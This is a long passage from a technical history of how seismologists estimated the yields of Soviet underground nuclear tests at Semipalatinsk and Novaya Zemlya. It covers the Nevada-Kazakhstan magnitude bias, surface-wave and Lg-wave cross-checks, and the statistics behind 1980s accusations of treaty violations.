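The United States had unintentionally tested the formula on colder ground. On 29 October 1965 it exploded an 80 kt device, code-named Longshot, 710 metres beneath Amchitka Island in the Aleutians. According to Schneider's *Long Shot, Milrow and Cannikin descriptions and historical videos*, the purpose was to develop and test equipment for detecting other countries' explosions and distinguishing them from earthquakes. Van der Vink and Paine report that analysts got 300 kt when they put Longshot's P-wave magnitude into the Nevada formula.

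This was an error of a factor of 3.75 for an explosion of known yield. Given the slope of the Nevada formula worked through below, it corresponds to a magnitude bias of about 0.46.

That number does not apply directly to Kazakhstan. Amchitka sits above a subduction zone, where a slab of cold oceanic plate descends into the mantle and can bend and concentrate seismic waves. There is no such slab beneath Shagan River. But Longshot showed, nine years before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty, that the formula could be wrong by a factor of almost four outside the region it came from.

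Nobody could repeat the check at Shagan River. Before 1989 the Soviet Union had released an approximate yield for only one explosion in that area, a January 1965 test that blew out a large crater. An explosion that breaks the surface probably sends out weaker P waves than a fully buried one of the same yield, so the 1965 test was a poor standard.

### Measuring the bias from outside

John Filson and Jack Evernden, the geophysicist who later called the charge of Soviet cheating a lie, demonstrated the bias in a 1971 paper. Evernden explained it in a 1977 report to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987), he and Gerald Marsh, a defense analyst at Argonne National Laboratory, reviewed the available methods for a general scientific readership. They stressed that the early studies came from within the Defense Department, which had cleared them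 for publication.

The best method would have been to put seismometers at the Soviet test site and record distant earthquakes. Rock absorbs a wave equally whether the wave is going down or up, so weak arrivals at a station mean that explosions beneath it will also look weak from a distance. North, in *Station Magnitude Bias*, compared some 400,000 station readings and found substantial differences around the world between the magnitude a station typically reports and the average of a large network. For decades the Soviet Union had published the arrival times of P waves at several of its stations, including one at Semipalatinsk, but it had not published amplitudes from stations at or close to its test sites. American scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council had begun recording in the region when Evernden and Marsh wrote, and the two men hoped the group would obtain the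 missing data.

Evernden used arrival times instead. P waves travel more slowly through hot rock, which also absorbs more of their energy, so a station that regularly receives P waves late should also receive them weak. Work in North America had shown that the two effects are closely correlated. Evernden measured how late or early P waves arrived at Semipalatinsk and in Nevada, then used the North American relation to convert the difference in delay into a difference in magnitude. The result was 0.45, with a stated error of 0.02.

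That error is implausibly small. It almost certainly leaves out the possibility that delay and absorption are related differently in Central Asia, and a single station cannot represent the whole test area. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes (1991) later found that explosions of equal yield at opposite ends of Shagan River differed by 0.145 in mb, about seven times Evernden's stated error. The method also could not be used for the Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya, because no Soviet station was near enough.

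Wave speeds just below the crust give a rougher estimate of the bias. A seismic wave called Pn runs horizontally along the top of the mantle, at 7.9 km per second near the Nevada site and 8.2 to 8.3 km per second near the Soviet ones. Seismologists had found that P waves are weaker where Pn is slower, and a contrast this large implies a bias of a few tenths of a magnitude unit. But magnitudes measured at stations on similar rock can differ by as much as 0.2 even where the speed of Pn is the same. Pn speeds can therefore confirm the bias and its direction, but not whether it is 0.2 or 0.4, which was the point in dispute.

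Der and several colleagues estimated the bias from the shape of the P-wave spectrum. Absorption removes high frequencies faster than low ones, so a P wave that has crossed hot mantle arrives with little of its high-frequency motion left. An analyst who knows the spectrum at the source can compare it with the recorded one to find t*, then use t* to calculate the loss at the frequencies used for mb. This method put the bias at Semipalatinsk at about 0.35. Evernden and Marsh thought the method's assumptions might produce an error of as much as 0.1. If so, the result does not clearly contradict their own estimate of 0.45.

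Absorption is hard to estimate because analysts have to model the spectrum at the source, which they cannot measure from a distance. Small irregularities in the rock also scatter high-frequency waves in a way that is hard to distinguish from absorption. One contributor to the DARPA review called the step from a difference in t* to a difference in mb "highly uncertain". Seismologists had not settled how t* changes with frequency, and the contributor concluded that measurements of t* could not yet predict magnitudes.

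Estimates of t* differed widely. Studies of the slope of the spectrum, mostly at frequencies from 0.5 to 4 cycles per second, gave values of 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for explosions at American test sites. Two groups that matched the actual size of P waves from Nevada explosions got 1.05 and 1.3 seconds, and the contributor attributed the whole difference between those two values to how each group had modelled the source. At one cycle per second, that difference amounts to 0.34 magnitude units, as much as the bias the researchers were trying to find. The disagreement was less serious than it appears, because the bias depends on the difference in t* between two sites and not on its absolute value. An error in the source model largely cancels if it affects both sites equally, but not if the sites have different rock.

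Heat flow through the ground, which is unusually high across most of the western United States, and the electrical conductivity of the mantle, which increases with temperature, support the same explanation without relying on data from explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment also pointed to the absence in that region of a type of shear wave that normally travels just below the crust. These observations make it hard to doubt that the mantle under Nevada is hot, but they don't establish the size of the bias, because calculating how much amplitude a wave loses at a given temperature requires knowing how the rock behaves at that temperature.

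Comparing P waves with surface waves and Lg waves, which largely bypass the hot mantle, gave an offset of 0.3 to 0.4. Every method that produced a number put the bias well above 0.2, but the methods were only partly independent and most of the evidence was indirect. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the government derived its correction by averaging different researchers' estimates. Averaging reduces independent errors, but it does not correct for a mistaken assumption that several estimates share.

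### Hard rock and soft rock

The mantle accounts for only part of the difference in seismic signals between explosions in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The rock immediately around the device determines how much of the explosion's energy becomes seismic waves. Hard rock such as granite transmits the shock efficiently, while soft or porous rock absorbs some of the energy as it is crushed and its pores close.

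According to Sykes, the United States conducted most of its underground explosions in softer rock than that at Shagan River. He put the bias between Shagan River and Nevada at 0.3 to 0.4 for explosions in the same type of rock, but at 0.4 to 0.5 for the rock the United States actually used in Nevada. The right correction therefore depends on which Nevada explosions went into the formula. An analyst who takes 0.35 from a study of absorption and applies it to a formula based partly on softer rock will still overestimate the yield, because that correction accounts for the mantle but not fully for the difference in rock.

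Soft ground also complicated efforts to measure the bias from recordings at receiving stations. A layer of sediment in which seismic waves travel slowly amplifies the motion recorded by a seismometer above it, by a factor of up to 1.8 in the calculations that DARPA's contributor cites. At the Nevada site, stations on the loose sediment of Yucca Flat recorded larger P waves than one on the nearby granite, almost entirely for this reason. Without a correction for this amplification, the Yucca Flat recordings would make the mantle below Nevada appear to absorb less seismic energy than it does.

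### One magnitude, several yields

The official formula was secret, but Evernden and Marsh published one for large explosions at the Nevada site, based on tests in granite and in tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash:

log Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95

The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk rose to about 6.2 in the years after 1976. Putting 6.2 into the formula gives log Y = 7.75 − 4.95 = 2.80, and so a yield of about 630 kt. Subtracting the bias first lowers the result:

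| Bias correction | Corrected mb | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 630 kt |
| 0.20 | 6.00 | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 5.85 | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 173 kt |

Each additional 0.1 magnitude unit of correction lowers the estimated yield by a quarter. With no correction, the explosion's estimated yield is more than four times the limit, a flagrant breach. With a correction of 0.45, the breach might be considered slight, and a correction of 0.50 would bring the estimate to exactly 150 kt.

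Sykes later derived a formula for the south-western part of Shagan River itself, using explosions of known yield from several countries and adjusting each for the bias:

mb = 4.483 + 0.787 log Y

For mb 6.2, this gives log Y = (6.2 − 4.483) / 0.787 = 2.18, or about 152 kt. The result needs no further correction for the part of the Soviet site to which Sykes fitted the formula. P waves from the north-eastern part are 0.145 magnitude units weaker, so mb 6.2 there would mean about 230 kt. Sykes therefore divided the site into three areas, and considered separate formulas necessary for any P-wave estimate more accurate than a factor of 1.4.

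### The correction of 1977

According to Evernden and Marsh, the US government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977, although the evidence presented at the time indicated at least 0.40 for Semipalatinsk. Elsewhere in the same article they are less certain of the official figure, calling it "presumably 0.2". Van der Vink and Paine give no number, but the half-size correction they describe fits 0.2 well. The evidence for 0.40 presumably included Evernden's own 1977 report, so on this point he was judging the reception of his own work.

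The two accounts differ about the reason. Evernden and Marsh call the value a "bureaucratic fiat" and say the government never explained it, while van der Vink and Paine attribute it to the AFTAC panel's deliberately "conservative" approach. Both may be right, since the panel worked in secret and may have had a reason it didn't share with outsiders.

The published formula helps explain why the smaller correction caused so little trouble at first. Immediately after the limit took effect, the largest Soviet magnitudes were about 5.8. Without a correction, that gives 200 kt, which is consistent with the apparent violations of 1976. Subtracting 0.2 from the magnitude lowers the estimate to 112 kt, so the smaller correction put the tests then on record well within the limit. The protests resumed only when Soviet magnitudes climbed towards 6.2 and estimates made with the same correction rose to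 about 355 kt. The full correction of 0.45 puts the early tests at about 55 kt, which implies the restraint in early Soviet testing that the Heritage Foundation found hard to believe.

This kind of caution has some merit, because AFTAC's job was to notice violations, and missing a real one is a more serious failure than raising a false alarm that is then examined more closely. But it also makes false alarms more likely. The next table shows how often an explosion would appear to exceed 150 kt if the true bias were 0.4 and random error alone amounted to a factor of 2.

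| True yield | With a correction of 0.4 | With a correction of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 75 kt | 2.5% | 37% |
| 100 kt | 13% | 68% |
| 150 kt | 50% | 95% |
| 200 kt | 79% | 99% |
| 300 kt | 97.5% | over 99.9% |

The low correction barely improved detection of large violations, because a 300 kt test would rarely have been missed anyway. It helped more with moderate ones, reducing the chance of missing a 200 kt test from about one in five to less than one in a hundred. But with the low correction, a legal 100 kt test appears to exceed the limit about two times in three, and a test at exactly 150 kt nearly always does.

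Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the estimate is used. If officials use it to decide which tests to examine more closely, many false alarms may be tolerable. But the same estimate is a poor basis for telling Congress that a violation is likely, because that judgment has to rest on the most probable value of the bias, not on one chosen to be safe. The panel could have separated the two uses by reporting the most probable yield with its range of uncertainty and letting policymakers decide how much risk of missing a violation they would accept.

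Every estimate shared the error, so the fifteen apparent violations that the Heritage Foundation counted were not independent pieces of evidence. The error also mattered beyond compliance, because the US government used yield estimates to judge the effectiveness of Soviet strategic forces. Overestimating yields is not obviously cautious for that purpose, since it may lead to expensive preparations against weapons that do not exist.

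Over the following decade, government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and the Office of Technology Assessment reports that the government raised the correction several times. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia, told a House intelligence subcommittee in May 1986 that Evernden's 1977 argument had needed only slight changes to some details. Evernden and Marsh wrote in August 1987 that the government was only then moving towards the proper value.

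### Why the critics did not agree

The seismologists who rejected the official correction disagreed about what should replace it. Evernden and Marsh held to 0.45 for Semipalatinsk and accepted 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya. Der's spectral work indicated about 0.35 for Semipalatinsk too. A test that the Nevada formula puts at 230 kt with a correction of 0.35 comes out at 173 kt with 0.45, so people who agreed that the government's estimates were wrong could still disagree about whether a given test was close to the limit.

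Some of this disagreement is only apparent. A bias of 0.35 measured between sites with the same rock and a bias of 0.45 measured against Nevada as a whole can both be correct. Sykes built his formula with a bias of 0.351, which Der and colleagues had published for the south-western part of Shagan River, but it gives a lower yield for mb 6.2 than Evernden and Marsh got with 0.45. This is because the formulas imply different magnitudes for Nevada. At 150 kt, subtracting 0.351 from Sykes's formula gives a magnitude of about 5.84 for hard rock in Nevada, whereas Evernden and Marsh's formula gives 5.70. Combining their Nevada formula with his Shagan River formula therefore implies a total difference of 0.49, near the top of the range that Sykes gave for Nevada's softer rocks.

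Some of the disagreement between the estimates is real. Evernden derived his 0.45 from delays in travel time, which reflect the mantle more than the rock around the explosion, so an allowance for rock type cannot fully explain why his value differs from the spectral one. The researchers also used different magnitudes for the same explosions. Evernden and Marsh took many of theirs from the routine bulletins of the National Earthquake Information Service, while Sykes recalculated his to correct for consistent biases at individual stations. A change of only 0.05 in the average magnitude alters the estimated yield by about 15 percent.

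Even the largest proposed correction did not bring every test below the limit. With a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of 155 to 195 kt for the five largest explosions at Semipalatinsk since 1978, averaging about 175 kt. Random error was too small to explain the excess, since they put the uncertainty of that average at only 5 to 10 kt if the formula was right. They suggested that the bias might be greater still, that the local rock might have strengthened the P waves, or that the formula might be slightly off. An error of little more than 0.05 magnitude units would have been enough to explain the excess. They admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated any of these explanations, and that the tests might have been somewhat above 150 kt. They favoured a seismological cause partly because they saw no technical advantage for the Soviet Union in testing at 175 kt rather than 150.

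The bias may also vary with yield, so a value derived from small explosions may not apply to large ones. The US government used a fixed value chosen for explosions near 150 kt. In 1996, after yields at both sites had become known, the Russian geophysicist Vitaly Adushkin published formulas with a different slope for each site. The National Academies quote them as mb = 3.87 + 0.86 log Y for Nevada and mb = 4.45 + 0.77 log Y for eastern Kazakhstan. The formulas differ by 0.49 magnitude units at 10 kt and 0.38 at 150 kt. The explosions of known yield therefore support a bias near the treaty limit that is between Der's and Evernden's figures and nearly twice the 1977 correction.

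## Surface waves and Lg waves as independent checks

Analysts could estimate Soviet yields from Rayleigh and Lg waves, which stay near the surface, without first agreeing on the P-wave bias. These waves gave lower yields than P waves did for the same explosions, as expected if hot rock beneath Nevada had led analysts to overestimate Soviet yields from P waves.

Rayleigh waves lose much less to absorption than P waves do, mainly because their period is longer. A wave with a 20-second period completes one cycle while a P wave completes about twenty. The difference in t* that lowers a P-wave magnitude by 0.34 would lower the magnitude of a 20-second wave by only 0.017. Evernden and Marsh add that explosions of equal yield in hard rock produce much the same long-period ground motion everywhere, so a single formula relating Ms to yield should work for hard rock in any country.

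Lg waves vibrate about once a second, as P waves do, so the mantle would weaken them too if the crust did not trap them.

An early comparison reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment showed that North American explosions had a lower mb than Eurasian explosions with the same Ms. This proved that one of the two magnitudes depended on the region, but not which one. The P waves could still have been reliable if Soviet surface waves were unusually weak.

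### The 1984 surface-wave study

Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, measured both magnitudes for the larger Soviet weapons tests from the start of the limit in 1976 to the end of 1982. Their formula was

Ms = 2.16 + 0.97 log Y

which they had fitted to explosions of announced yield in various parts of the world. It puts a 150 kt explosion at Ms 4.27 and a 300 kt explosion at 4.56.

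At the Kazakh site they applied the formula only to explosions that had released little or no stress stored in the surrounding rock, because releasing that stress also generates surface waves. They used the resulting yields to determine the relation between mb and yield at that site, then used that relation to estimate the yields of the other explosions from their P waves. This method calibrated the P waves with surface waves from the same site, so it needed no correction carried over from Nevada.

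The seven largest Soviet explosions had nearly identical estimated yields, close to 150 kt. People who believed the Soviet Union was cheating had put the yields between 260 and 800 kt, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*, a popular account from Alaska. By the 1984 formula, an 800 kt explosion should produce Rayleigh waves about five times as large as those from a 150 kt explosion, so an error that large would be hard to miss. A 260 kt explosion should produce waves only 1.7 times as large, which made the lower end of the accusers' range harder to exclude.

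The method also produced high yield estimates for some Soviet tests. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya, 1964-1976* used surface and body waves to estimate the yields of 15 tests at the Arctic site and found a cluster of six near 500 kt.

### Thirty-three explosions measured two ways

Evernden and Marsh took 33 Soviet explosions for which Sykes and Cifuentes had published both magnitudes, and calculated each yield twice. For the P-wave yield they used their Nevada formula. For the surface-wave yield they used

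log Y = 0.762 Ms − 1

which also came from explosions of known yield at many sites. With no bias correction, the P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. Plotted against each other on logarithmic scales, the two sets scattered around a straight line with a slope of about 1, so the discrepancy was much the same for small and large tests. A single constant subtracted from mb could therefore remove most of it.

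They repeated the calculation with three values of that constant. A correction of 0.35 fitted the Novaya Zemlya tests well, and 0.45 fitted those at Semipalatinsk better. The official 0.2 was too small for either site. If these best-fitting values are exact, the Nevada formula leaves the following discrepancies:

| Bias correction | P-wave yield ÷ surface-wave yield, Semipalatinsk | P-wave yield ÷ surface-wave yield, Novaya Zemlya |
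|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.35 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

With the correction adopted in 1977, yield estimates from P waves were still about twice those from surface waves for the same tests at Semipalatinsk.

The agreement at 0.45 does not in itself confirm that value, because Evernden and Marsh chose the correction that produced it. But Evernden had also obtained 0.45 from the delays of P waves, without using surface waves, and that supports it. The yields still depend on the formula for Ms, on which the critics differed. At Ms 4.27, the 1984 formula gives 150 kt, while Evernden and Marsh's gives about 180 kt. With the 1984 formula, they would have needed a bias about 0.06 larger to match the surface waves of explosions that size, which would have lowered their average for the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk from 175 kt to a little under 150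 kt. At least for large explosions, the excess they could not explain is no bigger than the difference between two published formulas for surface waves.

### Stress stored in the rock

The main objection to estimating yields from surface waves was that the explosion is not the only source of the waves. Most rock is under stress from slow movements of the Earth's crust, typically 10 to 100 bars in earthquake-prone areas. An explosion leaves a ball of shattered rock that can no longer support this stress, and the rock around it shifts as the stress readjusts. This movement radiates waves like those of an earthquake, which mix with the waves from the explosion. *A Comparative Study of the Elastic Wave Radiation from Earthquakes* concluded that the extra waves probably came from stress relaxing around the shattered zone rather than from an earthquake triggered by the explosion.

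The effect on Ms depends on how the rock moves. When blocks slip sideways past each other, they strengthen the Rayleigh waves in some directions and weaken them in others, so an average over stations all round the site hardly changes. When one block is pushed up over another (thrust faulting), the extra waves partly cancel those from the explosion and lower the average. Sykes found that thrust faulting predominated at Shagan River. Stress release there would make tests look smaller than they were, so critics who thought the official yield estimates were too high could not dismiss the objection.

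Stress release would have to reduce Ms by 0.29, roughly halving the amplitude of the Rayleigh waves, to make a 300 kt test look like a 150 kt one. This is possible for some explosions, but analysts can recognise them by their Love waves, which are surface waves that shake the ground horizontally, at right angles to their direction of travel. A perfectly symmetrical explosion in uniform, unstressed rock produces no Love waves, so strong ones show that the rock has released a good deal of stress.

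Sykes used this to correct Ms. He measured Love waves (LQ) and Rayleigh waves (LR) with periods of 18 to 21 seconds at stations in Eurasia, using only paths that ran almost wholly across land, because crossing the edge of a continent distorts surface waves. He then calculated the yield from

Ms + B (LQ/LR) = 2.16 + 0.97 log Y

(His paper prints the ratio inverted, which would give the largest correction to explosions with the weakest Love waves.) The average value of B was 0.45. If Love waves are a fifth as large as Rayleigh waves, the correction raises Ms by 0.09 and the yield by about a quarter. At a ratio of 0.60, it raises Ms by 0.27 and nearly doubles the yield. Sykes applied the correction only at ratios below 0.60. At higher ratios, an analyst needs a moment tensor, a full description of the forces acting in every direction at the source.

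This value of B is somewhat circular, since Sykes obtained it by comparing surface waves with yields he had already calculated from P or Lg waves. But he and Cifuentes had earlier found 0.43 from a smaller group of Shagan River explosions for which other researchers had published moment tensors. When Sykes used 0.43 instead, the surface-wave yields barely changed. He then used these yields to calculate the constant in the P-wave formula for Shagan River, and it was nearly the same as the one he had obtained by assuming a bias of 0.35 from studies of absorption. This is the best answer to the objection, because this time the surface waves were corrected for stress release without using P-wave yields.

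The seismic moment allows a more thorough correction. It measures the strength of the explosion-like force at the source, and analysts calculate it by finding the combination of forces that would produce waves of the recorded size and shape. Using Rayleigh and Love waves at several periods and in many directions, they can separate the outward push of the explosion from the earthquake-like part and relate only the push to yield. Stevens calculated moments for 40 explosions in Nevada and 18 in eastern Kazakhstan in *Estimation of Scalar Moments from Explosion-Generated Surface Waves* (1985).

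This works less well when the stress release is large. Evernden and Marsh conceded that the assumptions involved might prevent anyone from determining Ms to within 0.1 for such an explosion. An error of 0.1 changes the yield by about 27 percent in the 1984 formula. They nevertheless reported general agreement by then that stress release had not seriously disturbed Ms for the large Soviet tests after 1976. That seems too confident, since Sykes continued to correct for it.

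Later work has found further complications. Pedersen and colleagues, in *Surface Waves from Lop Nor Explosions*, a study of the Chinese test site, point out that some Love waves turn into Rayleigh waves along the way, and that analysts will routinely mistake some of these path effects for source effects. *Vertical force scaling in seismic source models of underground nuclear explosions* examined tests at Shagan River between 1977 and 1989 and inferred that the depth of burial also significantly influenced their surface waves, which a correction based only on Love waves would miss. These problems limit the accuracy of yields estimated from Rayleigh waves alone, and Sykes found that such yields scattered much more than those from P or Lg waves. But they give no reason to think that the surface waves of all the large Soviet tests were only half as strong as expected for their yields.

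### Lg waves at Norwegian and German stations

Stress release complicated yield estimates from Rayleigh waves, so a check that used neither Rayleigh waves nor P waves was valuable. In two 1986 papers, Otto Nuttli of Saint Louis University showed that the size of one-second Lg waves gave a stable measure of yield for explosions in Nevada, then applied his method to tests at Semipalatinsk using records from a worldwide network of standard stations.

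The January 1965 test at Shagan River shows why this was promising. It left a crater 204 metres in radius, from which Ringdal and Marshall, in NORSAR's *Semiannual Technical Summary* (1989), calculated a yield of 111 kt. The explosion's P-wave and Lg magnitudes were both 5.87. Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula for P waves gives a yield of about 240 kt, while the Nevada formula for Lg waves quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment gives about 103 kt. Nuttli's magnitudes from those years tended to be about 0.08 lower than later Norwegian ones, and adding this difference raises the Lg estimate to about 130 kt. One cratering explosion cannot validate a formula, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that the Nevada formula for Lg would need some unknown adjustment in Kazakhstan. Still, both Lg estimates were much closer than the P-wave estimate to the yield calculated from the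 crater, without any correction for the mantle.

Ringdal and Marshall studied 96 explosions at Shagan River between 1965 and 1988. For most of the larger ones, they had Lg recordings from two arrays, which are groups of seismometers whose signals analysts combine. NORSAR in Norway had up to 42 working sensors, and Gräfenberg in West Germany had 13. Both are more than 4,000 km from the test site. Nuttli had measured peaks on individual records, but Ringdal's method averaged the energy of the whole Lg signal over an extended period, a band of frequencies and all the sensors in an array. This removes much of the random error from each explosion's measurement.

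For strong signals, the random error of the Norwegian average was below 0.01 magnitude units, or less than 3 percent in yield. Agreement between arrays in different countries is a better test of the method. For the 35 explosions that the Norwegian and German arrays both recorded best, the German magnitudes scattered around a straight-line fit to the Norwegian ones with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Sykes judged that a single Lg magnitude was often as precise as an average of P-wave magnitudes from 50 to 100 stations around the world. Part of the reason is that Lg waves leave an explosion more evenly in all directions, so an analyst does not need stations on every side.

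The Lg magnitudes also showed the difference in P-wave strength between the two ends of Shagan River, which Sykes later corrected for. Ringdal and Marshall attributed this difference mainly to mantle irregularities that focus P waves, although they could not rule out some variation in Lg. After they adjusted for location, the difference between the P-wave and Lg magnitudes had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

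Lg waves were precise enough to rank explosions very well by size, but converting the ranking into kilotons required at least one known yield. Ringdal and Marshall relied on the 1965 test's yield of 111 kt. Neither array had recorded that test, so they estimated its Lg magnitude in three indirect ways, which gave 5.91, 5.95 and 6.02, and used the average. Using the lowest estimate instead would have raised every yield by about 14 percent, and using the highest would have lowered every yield by about as much. Any error in the 111 kt figure would also put every yield off by the same percentage.

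With that caution, they put the test of 4 July 1976, which had prompted the first American protest, at 75 kt, half the limit. Their highest Lg yield for any explosion after the limit took effect was 169 kt, on 18 August 1979. Some of the other large tests can be compared with calculations by seismologists at Columbia that the Office of Technology Assessment printed, based on a bias of 0.35. All yields are in kilotons:

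| Test | Columbia, P waves | Columbia, P and Rayleigh waves | Ringdal and Marshall, P waves | Ringdal and Marshall, Lg waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 | 155 | 145 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | – | 189 | – |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 | 163 | 149 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | – | 139 | – |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | – | 136 | 141 |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 | – | 169 | 158 |

The highest figures in the table all come from P waves alone. Where a second kind of wave was available, it mostly brought the estimate closer to 150 kt, but the Columbia group had a usable Ms for only two of the six tests. For the September 1980 explosion, which had worried Carter's officials most, both groups had only P waves, and their estimates differ by 39 kt.

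### Why small explosions escape the check

Lg waves are much less useful for small tests recorded at long distances. Ringdal and Marshall could measure them reliably at the two arrays only for explosions with an mb of about 5.5 or more, equivalent to 30 or 40 kt. The signal from smaller explosions was too close to the background motion of the ground. The random error in the Norwegian magnitude was 0.009 for the 75 kt test of July 1976 but 0.089 for a test of about 15 kt the month before. Rayleigh waves have a similar limit, at about 50 kt.

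This mattered for proposals to lower the limit, but not for the argument about tests near 150 kt. Monitoring small explosions with the same accuracy would require stations inside the Soviet Union. Sykes thought that good stations there could use Lg waves to measure explosions down to about 1 kt, unless the explosions were muffled in a large cavity.

### What combining the waves gained

American scientists knew the true yields of explosions at the Nevada Test Site, so they could test how precisely each seismic measurement estimated yield. P waves were the most precise, with a factor of uncertainty of 1.45, compared with 1.74 for Lg waves and 2.13 for the seismic moment. Scientists working for DARPA found that the random errors of the three were statistically independent, so an explosion with unusually strong P waves for its yield was no more likely than any other to have unusually strong Lg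 waves.

This makes a weighted average more precise than its best ingredient. Each method receives a weight in proportion to 1/(log *F*)², where *F* is its factor of uncertainty, and the combined factor follows from

1/(log *F*)² = 1/(log 1.45)² + 1/(log 1.74)² + 1/(log 2.13)²

The three terms on the right are about 38, 17 and 9, so P waves receive 59 percent of the weight, Lg waves 27 percent and the moment 14 percent. Their sum gives a combined factor of 1.33, matching DARPA's figure. For a central value of 150 kt, the range shrinks from 103–218 kt with P waves alone to 113–200 kt with all three measures.

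According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most seismologists believed that the same method would reduce the factor to between 1.5 and 1.6 for explosions of around 150 kt in Kazakhstan. This is higher than 1.33 because nobody had calibrated the Soviet site, which left a systematic error. If the two kinds of error combine as just described, the systematic uncertainty is a factor of between 1.33 and 1.45, at least as large as the random error left after combining three waves.

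Combining the three methods reduces a systematic error that affects only one of the waves. Suppose an analyst subtracts 0.2 too little from mb, which makes the P-wave yield 78 percent too high in the Nevada formula, while the other two methods are correct. With the Nevada weights, the combined yield is still about 40 percent too high. This error is larger than it needs to be because the weights favor P waves for their small random error in Nevada and do not account for their bias in Kazakhstan.

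Averaging the yields from different waves does not remove an error that all the waves share. If rock at the Soviet site turned more of an explosion's energy into every kind of seismic wave than analysts assumed, P, Rayleigh and Lg waves would all give yields that were too high, and their agreement would be misleading. Ringdal and Marshall warned that their magnitudes, though precise, might not be equally accurate because they did not know the effect of the geology close to the explosions.

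Analysts can also introduce a shared error. Sykes converted Lg magnitudes to the scale of his P-wave magnitudes, then used a single formula to turn both into yields. Averaging the two for 66 explosions gave a mean factor of uncertainty of 1.14, but this measured only how closely the two wave types agreed. He thought the formula might be wrong by a factor of up to 1.2, and measuring more waves from the same explosions could not reveal such an error. Checking the formula required an explosion at the Soviet site whose yield had been measured without seismic waves.

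## What the scatter in the estimates could and could not prove

Explosions of the same yield can give different seismic readings. Even if American analysts had known the magnitude bias exactly, they would have estimated about half of all Soviet tests at exactly 150 kt to be above the limit, because random error pushes an estimate up as often as down. A central estimate above 150 kt was therefore not proof of cheating. Several such estimates would be evidence of cheating only if they were higher or more numerous than random error alone would produce.

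### How estimates of a 150 kt test spread

Errors in magnitude roughly follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, so estimates of yield follow a log-normal one, in which half the true yield is as likely a reading as double. The distance between an estimate *R* and the true yield *Y*, counted in standard deviations, is

z = 2 log(*R*/*Y*) / log *F*

where *F* is the factor of uncertainty. The 2 appears because a 95 percent range extends almost exactly two standard deviations each way.

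When *F* is 2, one standard deviation is a factor of √2, or about 1.41. Two thirds of the estimates for a 150 kt test fall between 106 and 212 kt, and half fall between about 118 and 190 kt. Only 5 percent fall outside 75 to 300 kt, half of them above 300 kt, so a legal test at the limit has about one chance in 40 of being estimated at more than twice the limit.

Less extreme misreadings are common, and a country that kept strictly to the treaty but tested repeatedly at the limit would almost certainly get an alarming estimate sooner or later. A 150 kt test has about a 12 percent chance of being estimated at 225 kt or more, which is at least 50 percent above its true yield (z = 1.17). If a country conducts twenty tests at exactly 150 kt, the chance that all twenty estimates fall below 225 kt is 0.88²⁰, or about 8 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment accordingly put the chance of at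 least one estimate of 225 kt or more at 92 percent.

A single high reading also does little to distinguish a legal test from an illegal one. Suppose analysts read 200 kt. That is the most likely reading for a 200 kt test and lies 0.83 standard deviations from the most likely reading for a 150 kt test, so it is only 1.4 times as likely from the first as from the second. Someone who had thought there was a one in five chance that the test was at 200 kt rather than 150 would now put the chance at about one in four. The same reading is also about 1.4 times as likely from a 150 kt test as from a 300 kt test. If the uncertainty were a factor of 1.3 instead of 2, a reading of 200 kt would be more than 10 times as likely from a 200 kt test as from a 150 kt test.

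### The testimony of 1987

In January and February 1987, Robert Barker of the Defense Department explained the factor of 2 to two Senate committees. He said that a Soviet test the United States estimated at 150 kt "may have, with 95 percent probability, an actual yield as high as 300 kilotons", or as low as 75. The State Department had published nearly the same sentence in August 1986.

Barker gave the right range, but his sentence misapplied the 95 percent probability, which covers the whole range from 75 to 300 kt. A listener could easily take him to mean that a test measured at 150 kt almost certainly had a yield of 300 kt. If analysts know nothing else about the test, the chance that its yield was 300 kt or more is about 2.5 percent.

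The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300 kt test would be measured at 150 kt or less fewer than one time in 40. The chance of this happening with both of two such tests would be about one in 1,600, and with all of three about one in 64,000. Strictly, the Office had calculated what readings a given yield would produce, whereas Barker had asked what yields might lie behind a given reading. Because the errors are symmetrical in ratios, the answer to both questions is about 1 in 40 for a single test, so the reply does correct the impression he gave.

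The figure of 1 in 1,600 is harder to defend. It comes from multiplying 1/40 by 1/40, which is correct only if the two errors are independent, but most of the uncertainty about the uncalibrated Soviet site was systematic. If the whole error were systematic, a second 300 kt test would be underestimated whenever the first was, and the chance of underestimating every test would stay at 1 in 40 for any number of tests.

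The error was probably part random and part shared. If the random part was a factor of 1.45, as for P waves in Nevada, a shared error of about a factor of 1.8 makes up the rest of the factor of 2. The chance that two 300 kt tests would both be estimated at 150 kt or less is then roughly 1 in 120, which is still small but more than ten times the published figure. According to the study, the normal distribution is also used for convenience and probably fits badly in the tails, which is where a number like 1 in 64,000 comes from.

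The Office of Technology Assessment itself noted that a violator could escape a credible accusation even with a reading above 150 kt, as long as it wasn't too far above. A 300 kt test would produce a reading that low more often than one time in 40.

Barker was therefore right that seismology alone could not exclude an isolated large violation. But he went further, telling the senators that the ability to test at 300 to 450 kt, "at least occasionally, cannot be denied the Soviets". At 450 kt the claim looks weak. Given his own factor-of-2 uncertainty, the estimated yield of such a test would be 150 kt or less only about once in 1,300 attempts, and would be more than three times the limit half the time.

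### The record as a whole

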